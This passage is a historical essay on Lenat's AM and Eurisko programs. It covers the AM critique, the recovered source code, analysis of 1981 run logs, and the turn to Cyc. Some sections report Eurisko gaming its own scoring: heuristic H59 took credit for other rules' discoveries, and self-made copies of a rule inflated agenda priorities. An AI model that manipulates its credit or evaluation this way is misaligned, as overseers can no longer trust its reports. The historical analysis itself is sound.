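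Eurisko also produced design rules, such as running the wires north–south in every second metal layer and east–west in the others. Most of its designs broke several of the standard rules for spacing components. Lenat saw this as an advantage because those rules are stricter than necessary, but a manufacturer would have needed more evidence than a few laboratory samples that the chips worked reliably.

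Outside opinions are harder to find. *Prospects for Expert Systems in CAD* (Stefik and de Kleer, 1983), a survey in an engineering magazine, says in one sentence that the program had "discovered several novel devices". Lenat's papers thank Mark Stefik for comments and for earlier work on AI in chip design, so he was close to the project. Johnson wrote in 1984 that the memory cell might be of limited use and that Traveller was still Eurisko's most profitable success. The fabricated device is good evidence that Eurisko's simulator was right about it, but neither article shows that a manufacturer wanted it.

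### Evolution and Go

In the evolution work, simulated animals competed and the fittest had mutated offspring. Eurisko looked for changes that tended to occur together in improved animals. For example, animals that became worse at fighting often did well if they also became better at sensing predators, so Eurisko made later mutations in the two traits more likely to occur together. A single generation could then produce an animal with thicker fur, more fat, whiter fur and smaller ears. Lenat reported that random mutation got almost nowhere while guided mutation progressed quickly, but he gave no figures. He said nobody knew whether real evolution worked like this.

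For Go, Lenat gave Eurisko general strategies such as the feint, the pin and the trap. The person who wrote these strategies had chess and bridge in mind and didn't know the rules of Go. Eurisko found specialised versions of them for Go. This is some evidence that the strategies were general, though a weak player can also use a trap. Lenat and a colleague, Ramano Rao, had also begun work on getting Eurisko to invent new games.

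### Which fields suit a discovery program?

Lenat thought that Eurisko had found both valuable concepts and useful new heuristics in only two fields, Traveller and chip design. He listed the conditions that a suitable field should meet, and said that these two met them best. Four of the conditions concern the field itself:

- People should have explored it as little as possible. A program can't yet match human insight, so its best chance is to go where nobody has looked.
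- The program must be able to run experiments, usually in a simulation. Nobody has explored the biology of other planets, but a program has no way to test ideas about it. A simulator also sets a limit, since a program that experiments in a Newtonian world will never discover Einstein's physics.
- The search space must be too large for a person to exhaust, but good results can't be too rare. Lenat wrote that if one chip in five were interesting, nobody would need an AI program, and if one in a billion were, the task would be hopeless in the 1980s.
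- It should have many useful heuristics and no good algorithm. Proving theorems in simple propositional logic fails this test, because few heuristics apply and people already know them.

The circularity Lenat admitted in this reasoning doesn't affect all four conditions equally. He had identified the need for experiments before the fleet and chip work, writing in December 1980 that in most fields a program couldn't easily gather its own data. In a 1981 report for Xerox, he named three requirements for a field: the program must be able to observe it, and the field must not change abruptly or too fast for heuristics to remain valid. He considered observation the hardest requirement to meet.

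Traveller was then a test of the other two requirements, because its organisers changed the rules suddenly. Mainly the general heuristics remained useful. Lenat and colleagues report that Eurisko won a regional tournament in February 1982 with a fleet it designed in the two days after a dozen rule changes. An abrupt change may therefore invalidate only the narrower heuristics.

The conditions on size and heuristics are harder to use as predictions. A researcher can estimate the number of possible designs in advance, but not the share of good ones. Lenat had to run the search to learn that about one chip in 500 was interesting. It is also hard to know whether a new field is rich in heuristics before somebody finds some. Go had an enormous search space, no good algorithm and centuries of known heuristics, yet Eurisko played it poorly. Lenat could answer that people had explored both Go and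 mathematics too thoroughly.

The lack of earlier exploration is therefore the condition that best separates Lenat's successes from his disappointments, but it also makes success harder to judge. A reader can see at once that Eurisko's results in mathematics are old or minor, whereas in a field without experts almost any working design is new and few people can say whether it is good. Traveller had a tournament to test the designs. For chips, the main judge was Gibbons, who had chosen the level of description, built the device and co-authored the paper.

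## How much AM did on its own: Ritchie and Hanna's critique and Lenat's reply

Anyone who knows some arithmetic can see that AM found the primes, so the dispute was about how it found them. Lenat's thesis gives a short account of the control structure and an appendix of heuristics in English. G. D. Ritchie and F. K. Hanna, two researchers in Britain, tried to work out from these how AM had produced its results, but found that the thesis didn't include enough information.

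### What the critics could not reconstruct

Ritchie and Hanna first made their case in a 1981 University of Kent report. The journal version, *AM: a case study in AI methodology* (1984), uses Lenat's program to illustrate a problem with the field. They argued that much AI research rested on large, impressive programs whose theoretical content was unclear, so other people couldn't build on it.

Ritchie and Hanna's paper begins by describing an older kind of research that John McCarthy called "look-ma-no-hands", in which someone writes a complex program, gets one or two striking printouts and publishes the fact. Later researchers usually added a theory of how the program worked. Ritchie and Hanna thought this could mislead people in a new way, because the program's success seems to support the theory even when the two don't match, and nobody tests the theory by other means.

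Ritchie and Hanna argued that AM's published control structure did not fit its published rules. According to the thesis, AM takes the top task, gathers the heuristics stored in the relevant slots, and runs them. But some rules in the appendix begin with conditions such as "After trying to...", which make sense only if the program keeps track of what other rules have just attempted. The thesis also says that AM blended some rules together in Lisp, and it dismisses some important steps as "hacks". The printed runs depend on rules missing from the appendix. A reader therefore could not rebuild AM from the thesis.

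The rule that led to the primes is a good example of the difficulty. Miller (1982), in *Analogy and Mathematical Reasoning*, a survey he wrote for a degree at Edinburgh, reprints it. In a shortened form it reads:

```
IF    AM has just looked for examples of an operation F,
      F takes things of kind A and gives things of kind B,
      AM knows more than 100 examples of A,
      F has given more than 10 results, and
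      one of the results, b, is a distinguished member of B
THEN  create a concept for every x in A where F(x) is b
```

Suppose F is the operation that lists a number's divisors. Each result is a set, so b should be one particular set, such as {1, 13}. But 13 is the only number with exactly those divisors, so the new concept would have a single example. AM's actual definition covers every number whose set of divisors is a doubleton, a set with two members. The printed rule leaves out how AM got from one set to a whole class of sets. It also leaves "distinguished" undefined, beyond a hint that extreme cases count, but two is not the smallest possible number of divisors. A programmer who had only the English version would have to guess at both points.

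### Lenat's replies

Lenat answered the Kent report in a 1981 message to a colleague, which Miller summarises. In October 1982 he drafted a fuller reply, which survives among his Stanford files. He wrote that he strongly agreed with the moral of the critique and wished Ritchie and Hanna had dissected someone else's program. He added that looking at AM's code again sent shivers down his spine.

Lenat said that Ritchie and Hanna had guessed many of the details correctly. He had left the first condition out of each printed rule to avoid repeating the section headings, and some of those headings were wrong. He also agreed that he should have stored the rules for judging interest as rules for filling in the Worth slot, and wished he had thought of it.

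Lenat's reply also explained that AM ran the heuristics it had gathered in order, then ran them all a second time. AM kept a detailed record of its work on the current task, so a rule could check whether any other rule had found an example yet, which explains the phrase "After trying to...". By the end, the heuristics for suggesting new tasks were no longer attached to concepts. AM kept them in one long list and ran the whole list whenever the priority of its top task fell too low. Lenat had moved these heuristics several times over the months.

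Lenat insisted that the control structure was still as the thesis described it, and that the complications were inside the rules. He had made similar claims in the 1981 message, where he seemed to concede that some of the printed rules were only a commentary on code that combined several of them, and then said that the control mechanism had no hidden subtleties. Miller thought those two claims were incompatible. The draft makes them easier to reconcile, since a simple loop can run complicated rules. But the summary of the control structure in the thesis's second chapter omits the second pass and the record of what other rules had tried, which both belong to the loop.

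### 243 rules or 150

The thesis gives the number of heuristics as 250, and the appendix prints 242 or 243, by different counts. In the draft Lenat explained that he had often written several rules as one block of code. Three rules for finding examples of a concept might work together, for instance, and he would print them separately in the appendix. Counting each block as one rule, AM had about 150 rules, some of them very large. If each block had combined exactly three rules, 46 blocks and 104 single rules would make 150 rules in the code and 242 in the appendix.

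The number of separate ideas was probably even smaller. Miller points out that rules 47, 52 and 55 all have AM try generalising a concept with few examples, in different circumstances, while rules 48, 53 and 54 have it try specialising a concept with too many. He estimates that about a quarter of the heuristics mainly directed AM's attention, and that slightly more than thirty explicitly constructed new concepts. Many others handled low-level tasks such as taking apart a recursive definition.

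The critics had complained of "obscurities" in the thesis, and Lenat replied that these low-level matters were central to why AM worked. He had begun AM as a thesis on automatic programming (getting computers to write programs), the field his adviser, Cordell Green, worked in. According to the draft, a fundamental source of AM's power was that it wrote tiny Lisp programs and tested them on examples. By "hack" he had meant knowledge about writing code in Interlisp, not a special trick for mathematics.

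If so, the hidden code did not contain the answers, such as a definition of primes. But with this reply Lenat also conceded the critics' main point. The thesis presents AM as a demonstration of what a body of heuristics can do, but he now attributed much of its power to a part that he had barely described there. He referred readers to his earlier papers on code synthesis instead.

The journal published the critique alongside a paper by Lenat and Brown, which attributes AM's success to the close fit between Lisp and mathematics. That explanation may be right, but it doesn't show which rule produced which result.

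The draft leaves much of the critique unanswered. Lenat conceded that he had not described the rules in enough detail. He promised to deal with most of the five general problems the critics listed, but the file ends before he reaches them. He also said he would not address their call for better reporting standards.

Miller's own check supports the complaint about missing rules. At task 29 of the long printed run, AM notices that the union of two sets is often equal to one of them, then defines the concept of a superset. Miller found no heuristic in the appendix that would make AM notice this. He called the concept crucial to AM's later development, but Lenat wrote that AM never took much interest in it, so this gap may not have mattered much. The gaps around the primes and the numbers mattered more.

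### Did Lenat fit the rules to the results?

In their 1981 report, Ritchie and Hanna also suggested that Lenat had designed the starting concepts and heuristics to produce the behaviour he reported. Lenat strongly denied this, saying he had designed almost all of them before he wrote any code and had changed virtually none afterwards. AM had also missed discoveries he expected and made others he did not expect. Miller accepted this.

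Lenat's thesis makes the denial look a little too strong. He reports spending about 500 hours coding AM and 600 modifying, debugging and experimenting with it. The project used about 500 hours of processor time, as much as 500 typical runs. He also writes that he added some of the heuristics to correct specific problems. For example, when AM kept composing Compose with itself, he added a rule against overly regular behaviour, which stopped most of it. When AM jumped between two subjects, which annoyed people, he added the bonus for staying on one.

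But these changes concern how a researcher should behave in general, and neither would lead a program to the primes in particular. It is harder to tell whether Lenat's knowledge of mathematics influenced his choice of rules without his noticing. He raised this problem himself in a footnote, arguing that an idea should count as AM's own only if neither the author nor the user had known it before, because the heuristics "might unconsciously encode a path to that knowledge".

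By that test, neither the primes nor unique factorisation counts. Lenat named only two ideas that passed. One was the numbers with unusually many divisors. The other came from the experiment in geometry, where AM applied Goldbach's conjecture to angles. If a set contains 0°, 1° and every angle whose size in degrees is a prime number, then any angle up to 180° is within one degree of the sum of two angles from the set. For example, 47° + 53° is exactly 100°, which is also within one degree of 100.5°.

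These results are modest, but they are the best evidence that Lenat was not steering the program. He was unhappy to see AM continue studying numbers with many divisors and Goldbach's conjecture, because he "knew" that numbers with few divisors mattered far more and that the conjecture was useless. He wrote that AM's reasons turned out to be unassailable in both cases.

Lenat called AM's heuristics "compiled hindsight" because he had taken many of them from the practice of mathematicians. He also compared AM's starting concepts to those of a child of about four. Miller disagreed, because a child may recognise a collection without being able to define one, whereas AM began with explicit definitions of sets, bags, lists and ordered sets, and of how they differ. This is closer to the knowledge of someone who has studied set theory.

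### The user at the terminal

Lenat wrote that all the discoveries in the thesis came from "totally unguided runs", meaning that nobody redirected the program. The user could still rename concepts and ask for explanations, and also supplied faster procedures in the long printed run.

Users could guide AM. To make it prefer sets to numbers, the user interrupted it, typed a letter to change a concept's interest, and named Sets. He then typed R to raise the interest and a number from 1 to 10 for the amount, and lowered the interest of Numbers in the same way. This changed the subject AM worked on but did not make AM any better at it. After the interest of Sets was raised, AM found some simple laws of finite sets but never got as far as infinite ones.

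When the user guided AM as well as he could, AM made its usual discoveries two or three times as fast. Lenat called this comparison unfair, because a user who pushes AM towards the primes already knows about them. Guidance could also lead AM to a few results it would otherwise have missed, such as the greatest common divisor.

The thesis gives two accounts of how AM reached unique factorisation, and their speeds differ by about the same factor. In the second chapter's excerpt, AM reaches the conjecture at task 80, while the long run takes about 180 tasks to get there. Lenat says that the user did not redirect AM in either. A different starting state or an earlier version of the program could explain the gap, but he doesn't discuss it, and a reader can't tell how much the runs varied when nobody interfered.

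Naming concepts was a smaller intervention, but it still influenced AM, since a new name was one of its reasons for the step from Same-size to numbers. The task had other reasons too, so AM might have reached it anyway, perhaps later. Lenat did not report a run in which the user typed nothing.

Names also made AM look more knowledgeable than it was. Lenat warned readers that most of AM's phrases were just tokens and that its apparent command of English was an illusion. Each reason on the agenda was an English sentence. Apart from storing and printing these sentences, AM could only check whether two of them were the same. "A slightly less restrictive concept might be more interesting", for example, is Lenat's explanation of a rule.

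AM chose its next task by itself, and Lenat considered the good sense of these choices perhaps its greatest success. The concepts he classed as losers received an average of only 1.5 tasks each, and the winners about twice as many. He counted two moments of great insight, in the two ideas that surprised him, and about twenty times as many moments of "stupid misdirection". For example, AM wasted time on the set of even primes, which has one member.

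### The tests that Lenat did not run

Lenat's experiments with parts of AM support his claim that he had not finely tuned its numbers. Changing the starting Worths slowed the program but didn't stop it, and neither did picking at random from the top 20 tasks. AM kept working partly because it gave low-priority tasks less time. When it picked at random, the average allowance therefore fell from 30 seconds to 15, and bad choices wasted less time than they might have.

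AM never found numbers after Lenat deleted the concept Equal, but Miller noticed that many of AM's heuristics check whether two things are the same without using that concept. AM could therefore still compare things, but it no longer had the record of Equal that other heuristics could generalise, including the definition that AM had edited to get Same-size. The result shows how much AM's discovery of numbers depended on that one piece of code.

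Miller also thought the geometry trial proved very little, because geometry was so similar in structure to AM's old field. He noted that AM spent much of its time restating its number theory in terms of whole-number angles. This seems too harsh to me, since AM also found congruent and similar triangles with its old heuristics. But Lenat's broader conclusion, that AM could expand even into fields outside mathematics, goes well beyond what a two-day trial can support.

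The most important omission is a systematic test of the heuristics. Lenat described the obvious experiment, which was to stop AM just before a major discovery, remove the rule it was about to use, and see whether it made the discovery another way. He decided not to run a series of these tests until AM was much further developed, because some rules only fixed specific problems and AM had never used others. He expected the tests to be entertaining but hard to learn from.

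So Lenat varied almost everything except the rules, which the thesis credits with AM's success. The rules were combined into 150 blocks, so removing one would sometimes have meant rewriting the code around it, though he doesn't give this as a reason for not varying them.

Dietterich had this kind of gap in mind in 1987 when he called AM a methodological failure, though he wrote that the same was true of other AI programs. Testing the heuristics would have helped to decide between Lenat's original view and Dietterich's, which was that a brute-force search with AM's operations would do nearly as well. If AM still found the primes with half its heuristics missing, the heuristics could hardly be the main source of its power.

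Miller's overall judgement was milder. He thought Lenat had at least shown that a program could explore a simple area of mathematics, form concepts and propose hypotheses, and that others could make progress by putting similar rules into a cleaner framework. Lenat then believed that AM had become less productive because it lacked specialised heuristics. Miller doubted this, and suggested that it might equally have needed stronger general rules for directing its attention, or some goals. He argued that mathematicians mostly make discoveries as side effects of trying to solve particular problems, whereas AM had no problems to solve.

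In *Learning from AM* (1991), a conference paper that became a book chapter in 1994, Ritchie observes that very little work had built on AM's apparent breakthrough, apart from Lenat's own Eurisko. He still thought there were general lessons for AI research in why AM had seemed so astonishing and why it was difficult to replicate or extend. Haase, who had come closest to replicating it, could talk to Lenat. Everyone else had to work from the English rules until the source code was discovered in 2023 and the rules could be compared with the Lisp.

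## The unreleased source code and its recovery

Lenat's thesis includes directions for copying AM. It gives the program's location on the SUMEX computer at Stanford and names the file to load first, LT, which then loads three others, TOP6, CON6 and UTIL6. "So if you want to steal AM, take all four files!" Lenat wrote. According to White_Flame, AM was technically available to people at Stanford at the time, but no copy remained in public circulation.

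Lenat was far more guarded with Eurisko than with AM. He never released its code, and when people asked him in later decades, he said he hadn't kept a copy of either program.

### Doubts about an unseen program

*Some documents on AM and EURISKO*, a Paraprogramming Dispatches blog post written before the code was discovered, blames AM's informal pseudocode for misunderstandings in later criticism. Ritchie and Hanna were harsher and thought nobody could rebuild AM from its description. People did build programs like AM. Haase wrote Cyrano, and the blog post mentions Pythagoras, a basic version of AM in a textbook by Steven Tanimoto. Neither program covered Eurisko's work on fleet or chip design.

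Some sceptics wrote online that there was no credible documentation of Eurisko's achievements and that nobody but Lenat had ever seen its code. The first claim goes too far, because a magazine printed the 1981 fleet, Gibbons built one of the chip designs, and Haase spent some hours with the program at Xerox. But outsiders still couldn't see the rules that had produced the results, so they couldn't judge how much came from Eurisko and how much from Lenat. Others wondered whether Lenat still had the code, perhaps as company property.

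The 1983 paper on Eurisko prints several units slot by slot, so White_Flame went too far in thinking that Lenat had carefully avoided technical details in his papers. But the paper doesn't include the program, and readers had no way to check whether the printed units were typical.

### The find in the Stanford backups

On 24 November 2023, White_Flame remarked in an online chat that it was funny how Lenat had told people where to find AM's code and then, a few years later, become so protective of his software. The name "AM" is useless as a search term, so White_Flame searched for the file names in the thesis and found them in SAILDART, an online archive of backup tapes from Stanford's first AI laboratory.

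Bruce Baumgart created the archive. In SAILDART (2018), a draft book about it, he mentions that his thesis adviser, Lisp designer John McCarthy, asked him to take on the tapes.

Lenat's files were in the archive under his initials, DBL. A password had protected them until he died, so earlier searches missed them. Lenat may have been telling the truth when he said he had not kept a copy, since the surviving copy was on the laboratory's tapes.

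AM had its own project area, but the Eurisko and Traveller files were scattered across others. Lenat had left an index, and by January 2024 White_Flame had sorted the files roughly by topic. One of the Traveller files is Housman's draft of new tournament rules. White_Flame described the code as dense and often uncommented, and thought it "might be complete".

The same programmer, under the name white-flame, published the AM files with notes on their condition in *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*. The files don't quite match the thesis. At some point Lenat had split TOP6 into two files, TA and TB. CON6, which by its name may hold the concepts, is much newer than the other files. The archive has older versions, and white-flame warns that AM may need one of them to run.

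These differences complicate any attempt to settle Ritchie and Hanna's complaint by comparing AM's code with the printed rules, because Lenat may have added or removed rules in the newest CON6 after the thesis.

The notes also argue that AM should be in the public domain because the US government paid for it through its research agency ARPA, and because the thesis encourages people to copy it. The second reason is better, since government funding doesn't by itself put a university researcher's work in the public domain in the United States. Neither reason clearly covers Eurisko, which Lenat never invited anyone to copy.

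### Running Eurisko again

A programmer with the user name seveno4 soon got Eurisko to run, "with almost no changes" according to White_Flame, who doesn't list them. It runs in Medley, the final version of Interlisp.

*The Medley Interlisp Project*, by Young, Masinter and colleagues, describes how Medley came back into use. Xerox had developed most of Interlisp at its Palo Alto laboratory, and development stopped some time between 1999 and 2009. In 2020 several of the original developers founded a volunteer project to revive it. They had fragments of slightly different versions from at least three sources, and needed a year to assemble them into a working system. Medley now runs on Windows, macOS and Linux, and in a web browser.

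Eurisko would have been much harder to run without Medley, which descends from the Interlisp-D that Eurisko used on Xerox's machines. AM ran in a 1975 release of Interlisp on a PDP-10. The blog post on AM and Eurisko describes both programs as typical of 1970s Interlisp, with self-modifying code and heavy use of functions that receive their inputs as unevaluated code. Common Lisp, the main modern dialect, has no such functions, so a translator would have had to rewrite them.

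To run Eurisko today, a user installs Medley, compiles and loads a file called EUR, and types `(Eurisko)`. An optional number from 0 to 100 sets how much the program prints, and Ctrl-D stops it.

The port shows that the recovered code is complete enough to work, which nobody outside Lenat's circle could have confirmed before. It doesn't show that the code can reproduce Eurisko's best-known results. The instructions cover only how to start and stop the program.

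### Two runs in March 1981

Lenat's Stanford files also include logs of Eurisko runs, which are useful for checking both the port and his papers. One log starts at 1:28 a.m. on 20 March 1981, about three months before the fleet work. Lenat had the program begin with perfect squares. It had no examples and couldn't find any because it had no data on squaring. It therefore squared numbers until it had 200 results, then went back to looking for perfect squares and found 200.

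The papers describe the same way of handling a failed task. The log also shows that the task's priority had dropped from 825 to 412 when it came back. Another suspended task's priority fell from 625 to 312, so Eurisko seems to have halved the priority each time.

Next the program found 78 prime numbers, but this wasn't a discovery, because a unit called PrimeNum already existed. Primes that appear in any other run started from these units wouldn't be a discovery either.

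The log also gives the purpose of several heuristics that Lenat's papers mention only by number, or not at all:

| Heuristic | What it did |
|---|---|
| H1 | If an action is only occasionally useful, propose more specialised versions of it |
| H2 | Delete a concept that leads to a lot of garbage |
| H4 | After creating a unit, look for instances of it |
| H5 | Specialise a unit by changing some of its slots, chosen at random |
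| H7 | If a concept has no known examples, look for some |
| H10 | If a task failed for lack of data, collect the data |

Lenat had pointed out in 1980 that the rule H1 also applies to itself. On 20 March Eurisko applied H1 to itself and wrote five new versions. These were five of the nine units it created in the first 118 tasks. The other four were variants of the slots Abbrev and Worth. Three of these differed from the originals only in having a lower Worth.

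In another log, Lenat (1981) recorded a run from the afternoon of 24 March, when Eurisko had 57 kinds of slot. This time it wrote six new versions of H1:

| New version | Change | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| H1-1 | Words deleted from the English description | None |
| H1-2 | Proposes a search for a concept's "SubSlots" instead of its specialisations | A different task |
| H1-3 | Rates its conjectures with the Worth of H1-2 instead of H1 | Very small |
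| H1-4 | Counts only an action's direct uses when judging its results | A slightly different condition |
| H1-5 | Worth lowered from 711 to 535 | The same rule with a lower rank |
| H1-6 | Classed as a "HindSightRule" instead of an ordinary heuristic | Could run at different times |

Only H1-4 changes the conditions for applying the rule in a way that a person might have thought worth trying. None of the eleven variants from the two runs is much like the version Lenat had suggested, which required an action to have proved useful at least three times.

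The program's changes to H5 were no better. One of H5's conditions limited how many similar tasks could already be on the agenda. Eurisko replaced "at least" with "equal to" in this test, so the new rule would run only when there were exactly seven such tasks. The new rule is more specialised, but it has no obvious use.

Lenat had complained that many generalised heuristics behaved just like the originals, and the logs contain attempts to specialise heuristics that failed in the same way. The logs come from an early version of the program, and Lenat reported that the hit rate improved as he and the program divided the slots further. But unlike the selected successes in the papers, the logs show what self-modification usually produced at that stage.

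### Copies that voted together

The 24 March log also shows a problem that Lenat doesn't discuss in his papers. When Eurisko later examined H5, it conjectured six times in a row that H5 was worth specialising. One of the six conjectures led to a task to find SubSlots of H5, which is the kind of task H1-2 would propose. The new versions of H1 were therefore almost certainly running alongside the original and reaching the same conclusion.

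Eurisko then listed the task of specialising H5 with 16 reasons and a priority of 1000. When H1 alone had proposed specialising itself, the priority was 709.

Repeating a reason had a similar effect. On 20 March, the task of collecting data on squaring had one reason and a priority of 824. In Lenat's log from four days later, it had the same reason listed twice, word for word, and a priority of 924. Other tasks with a repeated reason also had priorities about 100 points higher than similar tasks without one.

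None of these rules took credit for another's discovery, as H59 did. But a heuristic that produced many near-copies of itself could push the tasks it supported to the top of the agenda, even if none of the copies was useful. AM also counted similar reasons separately, but Lenat had written all of its heuristics, so their number couldn't grow during a run as it could in Eurisko.

### The code behind learning from mistakes

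The 20 March log offers better support for another of Lenat's claims, that Eurisko learned from its bad heuristics. During task 118 the user, presumably Lenat, interrupted the program and opened H12 and then H2 in an editor. The commands in the log mostly search and print, so it isn't clear whether he changed either rule. But they print the part of H2 that deletes units. In simplified form, with made-up function names, it reads:

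```
(COND ((WORTH-AT-MOST C 175)
       (ADD-TO-DELETED-LIST C)
       (RUN-EVERY-HINDSIGHT-RULE-ON C)
       (DELETE-UNIT C)))
```

If a concept's Worth had fallen to 175 or less, H2 ran every rule in the class HindSightRule on it before deleting it. Lenat's story of H12' requires a step like this, because in it Eurisko deleted the bad variant and wrote rules that would have prevented it. So the code included a step for learning from failures two years before Lenat published the story. The excerpt doesn't show how good the lessons were.

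The log doesn't show when that episode happened. Lenat wrote that H12 had succeeded many times before the program tried to generalise it, yet on 20 March Eurisko recorded that H12 had no known applications. But it recorded the same for H7, which had just proposed many of that night's tasks, so an empty record doesn't prove that a rule had never run.

### H59, the protected code and the fleets

White_Flame's account and the instructions for the port don't mention H59 or the layer of code that Lenat protected from the program. H59 probably dates from the spring of 1981, after the March logs, which refer to rules up to H12, and before the fleet work. A version from those months is therefore the best place to look for it.

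In the logs, Eurisko's new heuristics are named after their parents, as with H1-4 and H5-2, but H59 has a plain number like the rules Lenat wrote himself. Lenat may have renamed it, or the program may have used a different naming scheme when it created H59. Finding the H59 unit would probably explain the name, because Eurisko's units could record their creators.

If the protected layer is in the code, it should be easier to find. Someone reading the right version of the code could see what the layer contained and whether it controlled the lists of discoverers that H59 had altered.

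The 2024 Traveller forum post *eurisko lives* reported that the people working on the code had promised to release the Traveller material later. If that material includes a working battle simulator, players could test the 1981 fleet against the usual twenty large ships and compare the losses with Lenat's figures. They could also use the simulator with a simpler search program and compare its fleets with Eurisko's, a comparison Lenat never reported.

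Even a complete set of files may not include the winning version, because the files come from Stanford's backups and Lenat ran Eurisko for long periods on several machines at Xerox. A new run wouldn't repeat the old one, since Eurisko chose many of its edits at random. In the two March sessions it changed different slots of H1, though it started from almost the same material. Researchers could run the program many times from the same starting fleet and count how often it found something like Lenat's design. That would measure what the program could do without Lenat, but it wouldn't show what happened in June 1981.

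Lenat's morning reviews are harder to recover. The archive's files have dates, so if two versions a few days apart survive, a reader could list the heuristics that disappeared between them. But H2 deleted units too, and the list wouldn't show whether the program or Lenat had removed a rule. Similarly, a high Worth could be the program's score or a reward that Lenat typed in. A heuristic that Eurisko wrote overnight and Lenat deleted the next morning might not be in any backup.

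## Why Lenat moved from discovery programs to Cyc

Lenat could have answered many of these questions by continuing to work on Eurisko, as he planned to do in 1983. His paper on the program ends with a plan to concentrate on three-dimensional chips, the task that best met his conditions for automated discovery. He also wanted to work out how a program could find suitable new kinds of slot and detect when its representation no longer fitted its operations. In 1984 he instead moved to Austin and began Cyc, planning to put off work on automated discovery for about twenty years.

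### What Lenat thought of common sense in 1983

The 1983 plan did not include common sense. Lenat even thought that Eurisko had done well at Traveller partly because it had none. Most players designed their fleets by analogy with real warfare, and got the reasonable fleets that the game's designers expected. Eurisko knew nothing about real warfare, so it had few preconceptions about what a good fleet looked like.

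But the same paper also mentions that a machine had far fewer sources for analogy than a person, the weakness that later led him to Cyc. In 1983 his answer was to send the program to little-explored fields, where human breadth was least useful, but two years later he decided to give the program that breadth.

### The argument for building the knowledge first

Lenat set out the new plan in *CYC* (1985), written with Mayank Prakash and Mary Shepherd, his colleagues at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a consortium in Austin. They wrote that decades of research on machine learning, automatic programming and language understanding had convinced them that none of these approaches would scale up easily without a large stock of knowledge about the real world.

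Lenat gave a fuller argument two years later with Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had helped to create expert systems. These are programs that apply rules gathered from specialists to a narrow task. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) used Dendral, a program that works out the structure of a molecule from laboratory measurements, to show that enough knowledge can make search unnecessary. For one molecule, basic geometry allowed almost 43 million structures. Rules about chemical bonds cut this to 14.7 million, and rules about one type of measurement cut it to 1.3 million. Adding rules about a second type of measurement left only one structure.

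A program's specialized knowledge fails abruptly outside its own field. Lenat and Feigenbaum wrote that a program for diagnosing skin diseases might decide that a ten-year-old car with reddish spots had measles. People in an unfamiliar situation fall back on more general knowledge, or compare the situation with something from a different part of life. Their Breadth Hypothesis was that intelligent programs often need to do the same.

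Lenat and Feigenbaum then applied the argument to learning. A program that generalises from examples needs existing knowledge to decide well which generalisations to keep, so a program that starts with little knowledge will learn slowly. They wrote that this "ultimately doomed AM and Eurisko". The programs probably had adequate methods but started with too little knowledge to keep learning.

This led to a plan with three stages. A program that learns by discovery speeds up as it learns more, but every existing program knew so little that its learning barely sped up. People can enter knowledge by hand at a fairly steady rate, however little the program knows, so they would write down a broad base of knowledge first. The program could then learn faster by reading, and it would rely mainly on discovery only when it reached the limits of what people already knew.

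Analogy was another reason for wanting breadth. By 1982 Lenat favoured analogy as a source of new heuristics, and a program can only draw analogies between things it knows about. The 1985 paper gives a hypothetical example in which Cyc has matched medicine with warfare, so that bacteria correspond to enemy soldiers and drugs to weapons. Cyc also has a rule about using infiltrators to undermine an enemy from within, but no medical counterpart. It could propose a medical version of the rule and make most of the substitutions itself. Eurisko had few fields to compare, and Lenat had to type in the basic concepts of each new one.

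### How well Eurisko's record supported the argument

Neither paper reports an experiment that tested this explanation of why the programs' discoveries tapered off. Lenat could have given Eurisko the same problem with different amounts of general knowledge, much as the Dendral example varies the amount of chemistry. The Dendral figures support the narrower claim that knowledge of chemistry helps a program solve chemistry problems. Lenat and Feigenbaum acknowledged that they had less hard evidence for breadth and said they would otherwise have called it a principle.

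It's also unclear what changed Lenat's mind. The 1985 paper cites his article with Brown as part of the work that had convinced the team, but that article emphasised representation. In 1987 he and Feigenbaum wrote that they had expected the final limit on Eurisko to be computer time, and had hoped it would be the need to learn new representations. The need for common sense surprised them, but they don't say which result revealed it.

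Eurisko's results fit the new explanation poorly. It did best in Traveller and chip design, where everyday knowledge was of little use or even a hindrance. It did worse in mathematics, but it is hard to see how everyday knowledge, such as the fact that water flows downhill, would have helped there. The 1985 paper suggests a possible reply, that inventors and mathematicians often borrow ideas from elsewhere. It cites the mathematicians Henri Poincaré and Jacques Hadamard, who wrote about how discoveries happen, and Thomas Edison, whose motion picture camera started out looking like a phonograph. These cases make the idea plausible, but Edison's analogy was between two machines, so it needed knowledge of phonographs more than common sense.

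Lenat had changed his goal as well as his diagnosis. In 1983 he recommended fields so new that they had no experts. In 1987 he and Feigenbaum advised researchers to avoid tasks that required knowledge nobody yet had. Designing fleets for a new competition and designing three-dimensional chips had both been such tasks. The two pieces of advice could both be right, because the first was for people who wanted results from a program with narrow knowledge and the second was for people who wanted to build a program with broad knowledge.

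### Money for a decade

Cyc also needed a sponsor willing to fund it for years. Lenat and Feigenbaum compared the missing common sense to a mattress in the road. Each driver finds it quicker to steer around the mattress than to stop and drag it away, and each AI researcher finds it quicker to build a narrow system in six months than to spend ten years on the general problem. They also thought students might be running out of important experiments they could finish in two years. The 1985 paper lists funding for a decade-long effort among the things that made Cyc possible, and MCC hosted the project.

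Lenat had military funding before the Traveller wins. In his 1983 paper, he thanks the US Office of Naval Research, the defence research agency ARPA, and Xerox for supporting his work on Eurisko. Judging by its number, the Navy contract appears to date from 1980, the year before the first tournament. The wins may have made Lenat better known, but neither of the two papers that argue for Cyc mentions them.

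### Writing down what everyone knows

Lenat's team planned to work through a one-volume encyclopedia, entering both the facts in each article and the knowledge its writer assumed readers had. For example, the article on coke, a fuel made from coal, explains that people use it to extract metal from ore. It doesn't explain that the metal must be worth more than the coke and ore for the process to make sense. The team entered that fact, then generalised it to the rule that the products of industrial processes are usually worth more than what goes into them.

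Two sentences could require a lot of this unstated knowledge. One example was "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader infers that Wellington was alive when Napoleon died and that he heard the news. For a program to infer this, it needs to know that:

- people live for a single continuous period;
- people react only to events they know about;
- news of a famous person's death spreads widely, especially to rivals.

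To explain why anyone would pass the news on, the team then added a hierarchy of human goals, including curiosity and the wish to seem important.

The researchers planned to encode about 400 very different articles themselves. A larger staff would then add the other 30,000 or so, each time copying the most similar existing entry and editing it. Lenat and colleagues estimated that this would take about 150 person-years at one paragraph per person per day. They planned to measure progress by the number of new common-sense entries each article required. In late 1985, each new article required dozens. They expected this to fall to about one for every ten articles after the first few thousand. If it didn't, common sense would be larger or harder to organise than they had thought.

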